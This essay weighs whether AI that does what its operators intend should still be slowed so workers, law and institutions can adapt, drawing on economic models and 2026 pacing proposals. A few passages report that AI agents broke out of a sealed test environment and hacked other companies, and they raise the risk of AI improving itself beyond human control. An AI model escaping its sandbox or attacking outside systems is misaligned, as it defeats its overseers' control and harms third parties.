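# Should Well-Aligned AI Be Slowed So That Society Can Adapt?

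## The question and the terms it needs

Some economists, philosophers and policy writers hold that even AI that does exactly what people ask of it could arrive faster than workers, laws and institutions can adjust, and that governments or developers should therefore make its arrival more gradual. This argument does not depend on the fear that the systems are dangerous, which is the usual reason for wanting to slow AI. Critics answer that societies adjust to a technology only by using it, that organisations already adopt AI slowly enough, or that people will die waiting for its benefits.

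Suppose a developer builds an AI system that keeps books, files tax returns and prepares audits without error, follows its operators' instructions, and stops when they tell it to. Every firm in the country could get it within a month, or the rollout could be spread over ten years. By the end of the ten years, the system would do the same amount of accounting either way. The question is whether the slower rollout is better, and by enough to justify the years in which many firms go without the system.

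Some rough arithmetic shows why speed might matter. If accountants work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, one in forty retires each year. Over ten years retirement alone would shrink the profession by a quarter, provided nobody new entered it, and that part of the change would cost no one a job. In a single month retirement removes about one accountant in 500. The rest have to find other work in either version, but in the slow one they do not all look for it at once. (Economists have built proper models of this adjustment, and the economic case for slowing rests on them.)

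### What the assumption of good alignment removes

"Well-aligned AI" here means AI that reliably does what its legitimate operators intend and that those operators can correct or stop. Present systems fall short of this. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The question assumes alignment in order to separate two reasons for going slowly that people often confuse.

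Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, names three kinds of risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Good alignment removes the risk of losing control, but it does not reduce economic disruption and may make it worse, since a firm needs fewer accountants as the system gets better at their job. Alignment only partly addresses misuse, because a system that carries out its operator's intentions will also serve an operator who intends fraud.

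Other problems also remain under this assumption. Tax and liability law depends on having a human preparer whom a court can hold responsible. Two or three suppliers might keep the books of an entire economy, which would give private companies a great deal of power. Voters and small-business owners might have little idea what the system does or whom to complain to. Serious problems that remain even if AI does what its operators intend are usually called post-alignment problems.

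*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a borderline case, a gradual loss of control in which nobody intends any harm. Institutions hand decisions to AI because it looks cheaper or better, the resulting work becomes too complicated for people to check, and high-stakes choices end up without effective human oversight. Every system involved could be obedient throughout. For example, a firm could still be able to switch off its accounting system but no longer employ anyone who would know when to do so.

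### Development, deployment and adoption

"Slower" AI could mean slower development, deployment or adoption. Development means building more capable AI systems, whether or not anyone outside the developer uses them. Slowing it means lengthening the time between one generation of models and the next. Deployment means making a system available outside the developer, and a developer can slow it by holding back a finished system or selling it to a few customers first. Adoption is the spread of use through firms, public bodies and households, which can lag deployment by years. A government could slow adoption with an automation tax (a charge on replacing labour with machines) or a rule that a qualified person must sign every set of accounts. Bernardi and colleagues make much the same distinctions but call availability "diffusion" and what people then do with the system "use".

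Slowing one process may not slow the others. Once the accounting system is on sale, a two-year halt to development does not protect accountants from it. Halting deployment while development continues creates a capability overhang, a gap between what AI can already do and what is in use, and that gap can close suddenly.

Much of the older writing on slowing AI is about development. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes reducing the overall speed of AI progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. This list is sensible for Grace's argument, which is based on the risk of human extinction, but none of the three measures would do much to change how quickly firms take up a safe product that already exists.

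A second ambiguity is whether "slowed" means *later* or *more gradually*. A ten-year ban on the accounting system followed by release to everyone in one month is slower than immediate release, and so is a steady spread over ten years. Only the steady spread gives anyone experience of the system while most of the profession is still in place.

### What adapting involves

Adaptation, in the broad sense, covers changes in jobs, skills, law, institutions and habits that reduce a technology's harms or let people gain from it. Bernardi and colleagues focus on the harms, defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". Because this definition holds the capability and its diffusion fixed, adaptation means changing the conditions around AI and is distinct from slowing, which changes what AI is available and when. Their example is British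 roads, where speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians all helped reduce pedestrian deaths.

They break the work into a cycle that a society has to keep repeating:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI introduces or worsens.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Implement the suitable ones and measure whether they work.

For accounting, the first step means finding out before release what the system can do, then tracking which firms use it, which staff they let go and what goes wrong. The second means comparing policies, such as retraining grants and a new liability rule, by what each costs and how much it hinders useful work. In the third, a legislature has to pass a measure and an agency has to carry it out. Bernardi and colleagues see three obstacles at this stage: too few people understand the problem, institutions lack the capacity to act,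 and countries fail to coordinate. They cite smoking as a warning, because decades passed between wide understanding of its harms and measures to reduce it.

The cycle helps clarify what "time to adapt" means. A year of delay helps only if somebody uses it to work on one of the three steps. Part of the first step cannot happen in advance, because nobody can record how firms use a system before any firm has it. Advocates of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and the public learn from each, build on this point.

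Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which they say gives society more time to adapt, but they do not call for a general slowdown. They also expect restrictions to become less workable as AI gets cheaper to build. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

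### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the case for slowing well-aligned AI runs as follows:

1. Fast change causes harm that slower change would avoid.
2. People and institutions would use the time gained.
3. Slowing is feasible.
4. The benefit of slowing exceeds its cost.
5. No cheaper remedy does as well.

Conclusion: well-aligned AI should arrive more slowly than it otherwise would.

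The conclusion depends on all five premises, and each of the main objections is to one of them. People who think labour markets absorb shocks quickly reject premise 1. So do people who think organisations take years to adopt anything, because they don't expect the change to be fast. People reject premise 2 if they think societies learn only by using a technology, or if they suspect governments would waste the time. The usual reason to doubt premise 3 is rivalry between companies and between countries. The objection to premise 4 is that some patients would die before a delayed treatment reached them. Economists who would rather pay displaced workers than slow the AI that displaces them reject premise 5.

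Premise 1 is more plausible for some harms than for others. It is plausible for job loss because of the retirement arithmetic. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that a major disruption to the labour market could bring hardship and instability that would be harder to address than the early stages of automation, though they do not measure this. The premise is weaker for concentrated power. A supplier that ends up keeping every firm's books is just as powerful if it took ten years to get there as if it took one month, unless somebody used the ten years to change competition law. For this harm, premise 1 therefore holds only if premise 2 does too.

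The answer also depends on how long the delay lasts. The first six months might be enough to write a liability rule, and the ninth year might achieve almost nothing, but firms and their customers lose the benefits of the technology throughout. One can therefore consistently favour a one-year phase-in and oppose a ten-year one.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Two older ideas about technology and law support premise 1, though neither directly implies the conclusion. The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that scholars of regulation have long recognised this problem, and they argue that AI makes it harder. AI systems may have abilities that their makers do not know about, and institutions have a poor record of predicting exponential trends. For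 example, the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year. It also takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also complains that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. In four years, Amodei writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

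However, a gap between two speeds can be closed by slowing the faster side or speeding up the slower one. Winter and Bullock want to speed up government by spending almost without limit on regulatory capacity, while leaving innovation nearly untouched. If that worked, premise 5 would be in doubt.

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will need changing. By the time the effects are plain, the economy depends on the technology so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. Winter and Bullock illustrate the early problem with the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once.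 The later problem could arise in accounting if a government decided it wanted human auditors after all, but firms had already dismissed their staff and universities had closed their courses, leaving nowhere to find them.

The dilemma, often taken as a reason for delay, has different implications for the two senses of "slower". A gradual spread lengthens the useful middle period, when effects have started to show and reversal is still easy. A ban followed by sudden release mostly prolongs the period before the effects are known, then skips the middle period.

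### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

Slowing AI became a mainstream proposal in the industry during 2026, mostly for reasons that would not apply to well-aligned AI. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and mentioned "societal structures" in explaining why, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). On 28 July employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

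The signatories mainly worry that AI will automate AI research and that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They are asking for the option to slow AI development, not for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considered this distinction central to the letter's success. A slowdown would allow time for work on emerging risks, security measures and oversight.

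Adaptation is a minor theme. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, added a personal comment that AI may progress far more quickly than societies and states can adapt. Anthropic endorsed the letter with the words "so society can prepare". Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" around new capability levels. That is an adaptation argument, but Altman made it just after the July break-ins, so he probably meant something closer to fixing software than to retraining workers.

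Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the fullest statement of the industry's case, but it gives the argument from adaptation only limited support. Amodei has two reasons for slowing development. The first is that AI's growing role in building its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun human control. The second is that the July incident showed what a more capable misaligned swarm of agents might do. If AI is well aligned, the second reason disappears, and the first survives only as a worry that obedient systems will improve too fast for everyone else. Otherwise, Amodei only mentions economic disruption among the risks and remarks briefly that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate.

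Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so there was no good use for the extra time. The September case depends on alignment researchers now having a good use for it. The essay's test also applies well to slowing AI so that society can adapt, where a labour ministry or a parliament would need to say what it would do with the extra time.

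Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) again rejects a pause and outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model could help improve later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. This is mixed evidence for premise 3, because a leading company voluntarily slowed down, but by much less than its chief executive thinks right.

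The delays are also short by the standards of social change. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay it by about four weeks. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are very uncertain. Even a delay several times longer than his highest estimate would be a small fraction of the ten years in the slow version of the accounting case.

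## The economic case: displaced workers need time to move

Automation can make a country richer in the long run and still arrive too fast, because new jobs for the workers it displaces open up at a limited rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI becomes able to do 100,000 jobs, other sectors can hire 10,000 of the displaced workers a year, and each worker loses $20,000 for every year spent waiting for a new job.

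If firms automate all the jobs at once, the last worker waits ten years for a new job and the average worker waits five. The waiting adds up to 500,000 worker-years and a loss of $10 billion. If firms automate 10,000 jobs a year instead, each worker can move straight into a new job. But firms then automate the average job five years later, so they and their customers forgo 500,000 job-years of savings. If each automated job saves $8,000 a year, they forgo $4 billion, and automating gradually is better by $6 billion. If each job saves $30,000 a year, they forgo $15 billion, and automating all at once is better by $5 billion.

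The break-even point is a saving of $20,000 per job, the same as the yearly cost of waiting. Even when moving faster is better in total, the workers lose $10 billion between them, or $100,000 each on average and $200,000 for the last in the queue, while the savings go to firms and their customers.

The illustration also assumes that pay is fixed. If pay could fall, a worker facing a $20,000 loss would accept an $8,000 cut to keep the job, and at that wage the firm would gain nothing by automating. Firms would then automate each job only when its holder left for another sector, so the gradual path would come about without any policy. If the machine saves $30,000, the worker would not accept a cut large enough to match it, so firms automate at once. In both cases, flexible pay would therefore produce the better total, but the workers would end up poorer.

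Economists have modeled two different objections to fast automation. One is that its harms fall on a small group of people. The other is that firms automate too fast even if we care only about the total effect and not how it is distributed.

### A temporary tax to share the losses

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, model the unequal distribution of losses. Their economy consists of "islands", each representing a type of job or a segment of an industry. A technology arrives that can do the work of certain islands, and its cost falls over time. Workers there can keep their jobs, but their wage drops to the cost of the technology, since firms would otherwise use it instead. Each year a fixed share of them finds work on an unaffected island, where wages are rising because the economy as a whole has become more productive. Eventually everyone has moved and earns more than before.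 Workers lose income only during the transition, but they could not insure in advance against being on an affected island.

The government can tax the technology and return the revenue to everyone in equal payments. The tax makes the technology more expensive, which raises the wage of the workers who compete with it. A small tax does this at almost no cost to output, because it stops only those uses of the technology that were barely worthwhile. As the tax rises, it starts to stop uses that save a lot of money. The best tax is the one at which the benefit of supporting wages a little more just equals the output lost, and Lehr and Restrepo show that it satisfies this formula:

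τ = Σ (ℓw / m) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln w / ∂ln k)

Here τ is the tax rate, and the sum runs over all groups of workers. The terms mean the following:

- ℓw / m is a group's total pay (ℓ workers at wage w) divided by spending on the technology, m. For the affected workers it starts high, when many of them are still exposed and the technology is rare, and shrinks as they leave.
- χ/χ̄ − 1 is how much more an extra dollar is worth to that group than to the average person. It is large if the group's spending has dropped a lot, which is more likely when its members cannot borrow.
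- −∂ln w / ∂ln k is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology, k, rises by 1%. If the technology barely affects wages, taxing it does little to help.

For example, suppose the affected workers, the only ones counted here, together earn twice what is spent on the technology. Suppose also that a dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average person, and that 1% more technology lowers their wage by 0.2%. The best tax is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%. If enough workers later leave that the remaining workers' total pay is only half the spending on the technology, the tax drops to 2%. It eventually falls to zero because nobody is left on the affected islands to benefit from it.

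Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to two past shocks in the United States: the automation of routine clerical, sales, production and transport work, and the growth of imports from China. They infer from workers' lasting pay losses that very few moved to unaffected work each year. At the rate they estimate for routine jobs, it would take about 26 years for half the workers to move, although retirement and new entrants speed up the change. The table gives their results, with welfare measured as the equivalent change in people's spending.

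| | Routine-job automation, from 1986 | Chinese imports, from 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected workers who move each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Affected workers' welfare, no tax | down 1–3% | down 10–12% |
| Other workers' welfare, no tax | up 8% | up 0.6% |
| Best tax in the early years | 7–16% | 6–15% |
| Most cautious estimate of the later tax | 2.5% by 2010 | 2% by 2005 |
| What the tax adds for affected workers | 2–4 points | 1–3 points |
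| What the tax costs other workers | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about whether workers can borrow and whether they can share the risk of being among the last to move. For routine jobs, the tax turns the affected workers' loss into a gain. For imports, it only reduces a large loss, but it leaves other workers hardly any worse off because the affected group was just 1.6% of the workforce.

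When workers can save, the best policy keeps the technology out almost entirely for four to five years and then phases it in. This is equivalent to announcing the technology in advance, which gives people time to build up savings and start to move. The result therefore gives some support to releasing the technology later, as well as more gradually, provided that people know it is coming and the release is still gradual after the delay.

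A third application is Colombia, which removed most of its trade barriers between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3% of affected workers moved each year, and calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their initial level in 2000. Removing the barriers as fast as Colombia did would have been justified only if around 20% of affected workers had moved each year.

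The model gives much less support to slowing *development*. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if the technology had advanced 50% more slowly, with no tax in place, welfare would have been 0.42% lower in the case of routine jobs and 0.05% lower in the case of imports. This is because a tax keeps the cheap technology available and raises money that the government can hand back, while slower progress forces everyone to use a costlier technology and raises no money. Once the best tax is in place, faster progress always increases welfare, because the government can use the tax to imitate any slower path it prefers.

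There are two reasons not to apply the tax rates directly to AI. First, Lehr and Restrepo leave out what firms learn from one another's use of a technology. If that learning is valuable, adoption may already be too slow, and the tax has to be weighed against the subsidy that would correct this. Second, the rates come from shocks that built up over about two decades. If the price of using AI fell as fast as the cost of matching GPT-3 did, tenfold in two years, a 7% tax would delay by about three weeks the point at which AI becomes cheaper than a given worker. A four-year delay would require a tax of 9,900%, effectively a ban.

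### Why firms may automate too fast even in total

Markets waste nothing in Lehr and Restrepo's economy, so somebody who did not mind the inequality would have no reason to support their tax. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a stronger conclusion. They argue that automation can be too fast even for a government that places no value on equality:

1. Automation cuts pay in the affected occupation. Workers can leave, but openings come up only now and then, a move may involve unemployment or retraining, and some of their skills are useless in the new job.
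2. Their income therefore falls early on and partly recovers later. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but lenders limit how much they can.
3. Since they cannot borrow enough, a dollar now is worth far more to them than a dollar in ten years.
4. Firms weigh the present against the future at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who are not short of cash. They take no account of the fact that automation lowers workers' pay in exactly the years when the workers most need it.

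Lower wages usually mean higher profits or cheaper goods for somebody else, so economists do not count them as waste, but here the timing creates a real loss. At an interest rate of 2%, $100 today is worth the same to a firm as about $122 in ten years. A worker who is behind on the rent might give up $150 in ten years for $100 today. Both could gain if the firm paid the worker $100 now in return for, say, $135 in ten years, but no bank will arrange this. Slower automation makes this trade indirectly by raising the worker's pay early in the transition in exchange for smaller gains later.

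Beraja and Zorzi prove that, in almost any economy of this kind, a government can help displaced workers without making anyone else worse off if it can both tax automation and influence how many workers change occupation. If it can only tax automation, the tax will leave some people worse off, but it still passes their efficiency test, which weights people to remove any motive for redistribution.

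They then fit a richer model to the US economy since 1980, including unemployment benefits and progressive income tax. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade, and falls close to zero by year 25. Since US tax law favours automation, temporarily cutting existing subsidies could have the same effect as a new tax.

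The gain in this model is small. Workers in automated occupations are better off by the equivalent of 0.80% of their spending, other workers lose 0.19%, and later generations lose 0.08%. Overall, social welfare rises by 0.20%. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, 0.20% is $100 and 0.80% is $400. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), a working-paper version of *Inefficient Automation*, estimated the overall gain at about 4%, twenty times as much. The revised version still supports some slowing, but the large change in the estimate is a reason to be cautious when citing the size of the benefit.

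It is unclear whether the gain would be larger for AI. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains in numerical experiments where the pay gap between automated and other occupations opened faster than it did in the historical data, and it would probably open faster if AI spreads quickly. But they also note in their working paper that language software tends to affect better-paid workers, who have less trouble borrowing. An accountant with savings can get through a bad year more easily than a cashier can. The efficiency argument is therefore weaker for AI that replaces accountants than for robots that replace cashiers, even if the accountants lose more money.

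### Models written with AI in mind

In 2026, several economists published models of other reasons why firms might automate too much or too fast. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker, it keeps all the cost savings, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market.

In a dollar version of their illustrative figures, a firm replaces a worker earning $50,000 with an AI system that costs $15,000, saving $35,000. The worker recovers 30% of the old income through a new job or benefits, and so loses $35,000. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $17,500 in sales. With ten equal firms, the firm that automated loses only $1,750 of this, and its rivals lose the rest.

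In general, let *s* be the cost saving, ℓ the lost demand, N the number of firms, and *k* the rate at which automation gets harder with each further task. Each firm automates until the difficulty of the next task equals *s* − ℓ/N, but the firms' joint profits would be highest if they all stopped at *s* − ℓ. The share of tasks they automate is therefore too high by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/*k*. With these figures and a large number of firms, they automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

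A firm that chooses not to automate would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, or $15,750 in the ten-firm example, would make each firm bear the full cost of its decision. Universal basic income would not do this, because it adds the same amount to demand whether or not a firm automates. Nor would a tax on profits, because it takes the same share either way. A monopolist would need no tax, because all the lost sales would be its own. The problem therefore differs from Beraja and Zorzi's, which would arise even with a single firm.

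The result depends partly on simplifying assumptions. In the basic version of the model, automation leaves the quantity of goods unchanged, so weaker demand lowers prices. Customers benefit, but the model omits this gain because it measures welfare as the sum of money wages and profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the gains when AI raises output. The basic version also assumes that firms' owners spend none of their profits in the industry. The problem is smaller in an extension that relaxes this assumption.

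Whether firms automate too much or too little also depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they move into better-paid jobs, each layoff adds to demand, but the firm responsible receives only a fraction of the benefit, so firms automate too little and the correct policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this outcome is unlikely at present, given how much displaced workers have lost in the past. Their tax targets how much firms automate, and it would be temporary only if displaced workers' prospects improved, for instance because the revenue paid for effective retraining.

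A tax could also come too early. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, divide workers into cognitive and manual types. In their model, the government wants to even out living standards without giving one type a reason to imitate the other. As long as cognitive workers are the ones tempted to work less and live like manual workers, the best policy is to *subsidise* AI, because AI makes that choice less attractive by raising manual pay relative to cognitive pay. Once AI has lowered cognitive pay so far that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, the government should instead tax AI and subsidise manual work. A basic income would not change either conclusion.

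This model does not include retraining or a queue for jobs, so it can't be used to work out how fast AI should spread. It can help in deciding when to begin a tax. An accountant applying for work as an electrician would be a better sign that it is time than an AI's high score on an accounting test.

Of the 2026 models, *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) is the closest to the queue in the opening illustration. In it, displaced workers enter a retraining system with limited capacity. If too many arrive together, the queue lengthens, wages fall in the jobs they are training for, and some of them give up work for good. The faster AI takes jobs, the more workers arrive at the peak. If AI eventually takes 40% of jobs, and going from 10% to 90% of that level takes about 22 years, it displaces 2% of the workforce in the worst year. If the same change takes four and a half years, that figure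 is 10%.

In the model, firms adopt AI faster than is best because none of them considers how its layoffs lengthen the queue for everyone else. Better retraining raises the best speed, so Levy Yeyati wants governments to expand retraining and then let adoption accelerate. The size of the problem depends heavily on the assumption that people who give up never return. If some came back when hiring recovered, faster adoption would do less damage.

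### If the government can compensate the losers

All these arguments weaken if the government can pay displaced workers directly. Jackson and Kanik (2026) give the most optimistic version of this reply in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. They distinguish workers whom AI replaces, workers who help to build AI, and workers such as doctors and teachers who use AI without being replaced by it. As AI improves, wages fall for the replaced workers, rise in line with the economy for doctors and teachers, and rise faster still for the builders. A tax on the builders could pay for transfers that leave all three groups better off than before AI, without slowing adoption.

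The tax rate depends on the goal. To keep the replaced workers' consumption at its pre-AI level, the rate has to rise at first but can fall later, because the same sum becomes a smaller share of the builders' growing pay. To give every worker an equal share of the gains, the rate has to keep rising. Jackson and Kanik also consider a monopoly that slows AI's spread by charging a high price. The replaced workers' wages then fall less, but the economy also produces less, leaving a smaller surplus to share.

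This reply assumes that people work just as much however heavily they are taxed. Lehr and Restrepo drop that assumption. They agree that if the government could pay only the affected workers, it would have no reason to tax the technology. But most programmes depend on a person's income or employment, and cannot distinguish a clerk whose job has disappeared from someone who has chosen to work less. When they let the government adjust both income tax and the automation tax, the best response raises marginal income tax rates by only about one percentage point and leaves the automation tax almost unchanged. The insurance that US taxes and benefits already provide makes the best automation tax smaller and shorter-lived, but does not eliminate it.

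Beraja and Zorzi estimate what it would cost to match the benefit of slowing automation by using wage supplements instead. The average automated worker would need $19,116, or about three and a half months of average earnings. For the workforce of 1980, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion, compared with the $551 million that Congress budgeted in 2022 for its programme for workers displaced by trade. They conclude that the benefit would be expensive to replicate. That is true for the government's budget, but most of the $1.1 trillion would be a transfer from some people to others. The economy would lose only the work and investment that the extra taxes discourage, plus the expense of running the scheme. A country that can identify displaced workers cheaply and tax without much damage should prefer paying them to slowing automation.

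### If slower change makes workers stay put

A tax that supports wages in a declining occupation also gives people a reason to stay in it. Suppose that in the opening illustration, with savings of $8,000 per job, slowing automation makes workers less willing to retrain, so only 8,000 a year move instead of 10,000. A queue then forms even though firms automate gradually, and the waiting costs $2.5 billion. With the $4 billion in forgone savings, slowing costs $6.5 billion, still less than the $10 billion cost of automating at once. If fewer than 6,250 workers a year moved, slowing would cost more than automating at once.

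Lehr and Restrepo test this by assuming that their original tax plan would reduce workers' efforts to move by 10%, 20% or 50%. The tax remains worthwhile in the early years, when few people could have moved anyway, but the government should phase it out faster. In some cases it should even subsidise automation by 2020, so that workers who know the subsidy is coming have a stronger reason to leave. This suggests that a government should commit to an end date at the start, because workers have less reason to leave if they expect it to extend the tax for as long as they stay in their jobs.

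Beraja and Zorzi point to an opposite effect, in which workers who cannot borrow may change occupation too readily because they need the income. If spells of unemployment are fairly short, a policy that reduces these moves improves efficiency, which strengthens the case for the tax. A government that wants to redistribute towards displaced workers would see fewer moves as a drawback, because more of these workers would stay in badly paid work.

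### If there is no sector to move to

So far, displaced workers have always had other jobs to move to. If AI could do those new jobs too, much of the case for a *temporary* slowdown would disappear. Lehr and Restrepo's tax falls to zero because workers leave the affected jobs, so if they could never leave, there would be no reason to end it. The efficiency argument would also fail. In Beraja and Zorzi's working paper, the market outcome is efficient in the special case where workers never move, because people do not want to borrow when they expect no recovery in their income. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms over-automate most when displaced workers recover none of their income, but the tax that corrects this would have to be permanent.

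Even if no other sector hired anyone, delay would prevent part of the loss to today's workers, especially older ones, and postpone the loss to everyone who comes later. In the illustration, suppose each displaced worker loses $20,000 a year until retirement at 65. If their jobs last another five years, a 60-year-old loses nothing and a 30-year-old loses $20,000 a year for 30 years instead of 35. People who would have entered these occupations after year ten find the jobs gone in either version.

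It also becomes hard to say when the delay should end. A ten-year phase-in ends with everyone in new work if other sectors are hiring, but if none are, workers have no more options in year ten than at the start. If automation saves $8,000 a year per job and costs the worker $20,000 a year, the calculation that justified the first ten years of delay justifies another ten, and so on indefinitely. But the saving grows as AI gets cheaper, and once it reaches $30,000, firms could pay each displaced worker the full $20,000 and still keep $10,000. At that point workers need a lasting claim on part of the saving, such as a transfer or a share of ownership, and further delay helps them only if the government uses the time to set one up.

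## The political case: law, institutions and public consent need time

If no other sector hires displaced workers, their lasting remedy is a transfer or a share of ownership, which a legislature would have to create and later governments would have to keep. The political case for slowing AI is that laws, public bodies and voters also need time to adjust. Deploying AI faster than they can adjust could do damage even if nobody's pay fell.

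### Laws that rely on human effort

Many legal rules work only because people are slow, or because there is a person to punish. For example, anyone may bring a civil case in a US federal court without a lawyer, but few people used to because it was so much work. They had to find a legal basis for the court's jurisdiction, state enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and follow procedures that vary by type of case. A chatbot can now help with all of this at almost no cost.

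Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for the effect in more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of the total for two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of cases with lawyers stayed the same, the number of self-represented cases rose by roughly 60%. The increase appears mainly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to set out a factual story, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, which flagged 1% from 2023 and 18% from early 2026.

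Courts cannot respond by hiring more judges, because only Congress can create the posts, and it has added few for decades. Self-represented cases end no sooner than they used to, and each now involves more activity. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases were generating more than two and a half times as many docket entries per court in their first 180 days as the average before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that takes up the court's time.

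Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, since everyone got the tools at once and there is no unaffected group for comparison. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests that economic hardship may also have contributed, and notes that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. But the self-represented share of cases stayed steady through the recession in that period. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar recent rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, which remained after adjusting for earlier trends. AI therefore probably explains much of the increase.

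The chatbots in this example may all be doing exactly what their users want, and some of those users have good claims they could never have afforded to bring. Restricting legal chatbots would relieve the courts partly by shutting these people out again. More judges or simpler procedures would relieve the courts without shutting these people out, and a delay would help only if Congress used it to add judges or simplify procedures.

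Professional licences and liability rules face a different problem because they need someone to hold responsible. A licensing board tests an accountant once and can later end their career, but an AI accountant has no career to lose, and its developer may replace it before the board finishes evaluating it. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes a similar problem with AI that controls robots. A cloud supplier may determine what the robot can do, while any injuries happen in a warehouse that another company runs. Legislators can decide who is liable, but this takes years. The European Union's AI Act has generally applied since August 2026, but its main rules for high-risk systems take effect only in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

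### Institutions that work in cycles of years

Some institutions would be slow even if everyone agreed on what to do, because they run on fixed timetables. A union that signs a three-year contract in January may have little say over an AI system the employer installs in March. Students who start a four-year accounting degree follow a curriculum their teachers set before they arrived. The rapid improvement in AI's coding ability that Amodei describes took four years, the length of a US presidential term, so a voter who disliked the president's response could not choose another president until the change had happened.

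Governments may also be slow to notice changes. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while workers continue to pick and pack. The workers keep their job titles, so employment statistics do not show the change, even if their hours and bargaining power fall. Liu proposes measuring how long it takes for such effects to become visible, for institutions to respond, and for support to reach the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations would not count as a response.

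Liu cites Germany to show how quickly a crisis can develop. The number of unemployed people there more than quadrupled in under three years, from about 1.3 million in mid-1929 to over 6 million at the start of 1932. The example is weak evidence about AI because the shock was a depression, not a new technology, and Liu stresses that slow institutions were only one of several reasons German democracy was vulnerable.

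One alternative to slowing AI is to have institutions act faster. Parliaments can pass emergency laws in days, and employers and unions can agree to reopen a contract. Winter and Bullock would give regulators flexible powers in advance but hold off on detailed rules, since mistaken rules are hard to remove. This approach could solve much of the legal problem but would do less about elections, because a regulator that can act within a week still answers to a government that voters may have chosen three years earlier. Relying on emergency laws would also cut out the debate that a slow legislative process allows.

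### Consent while refusal is still possible

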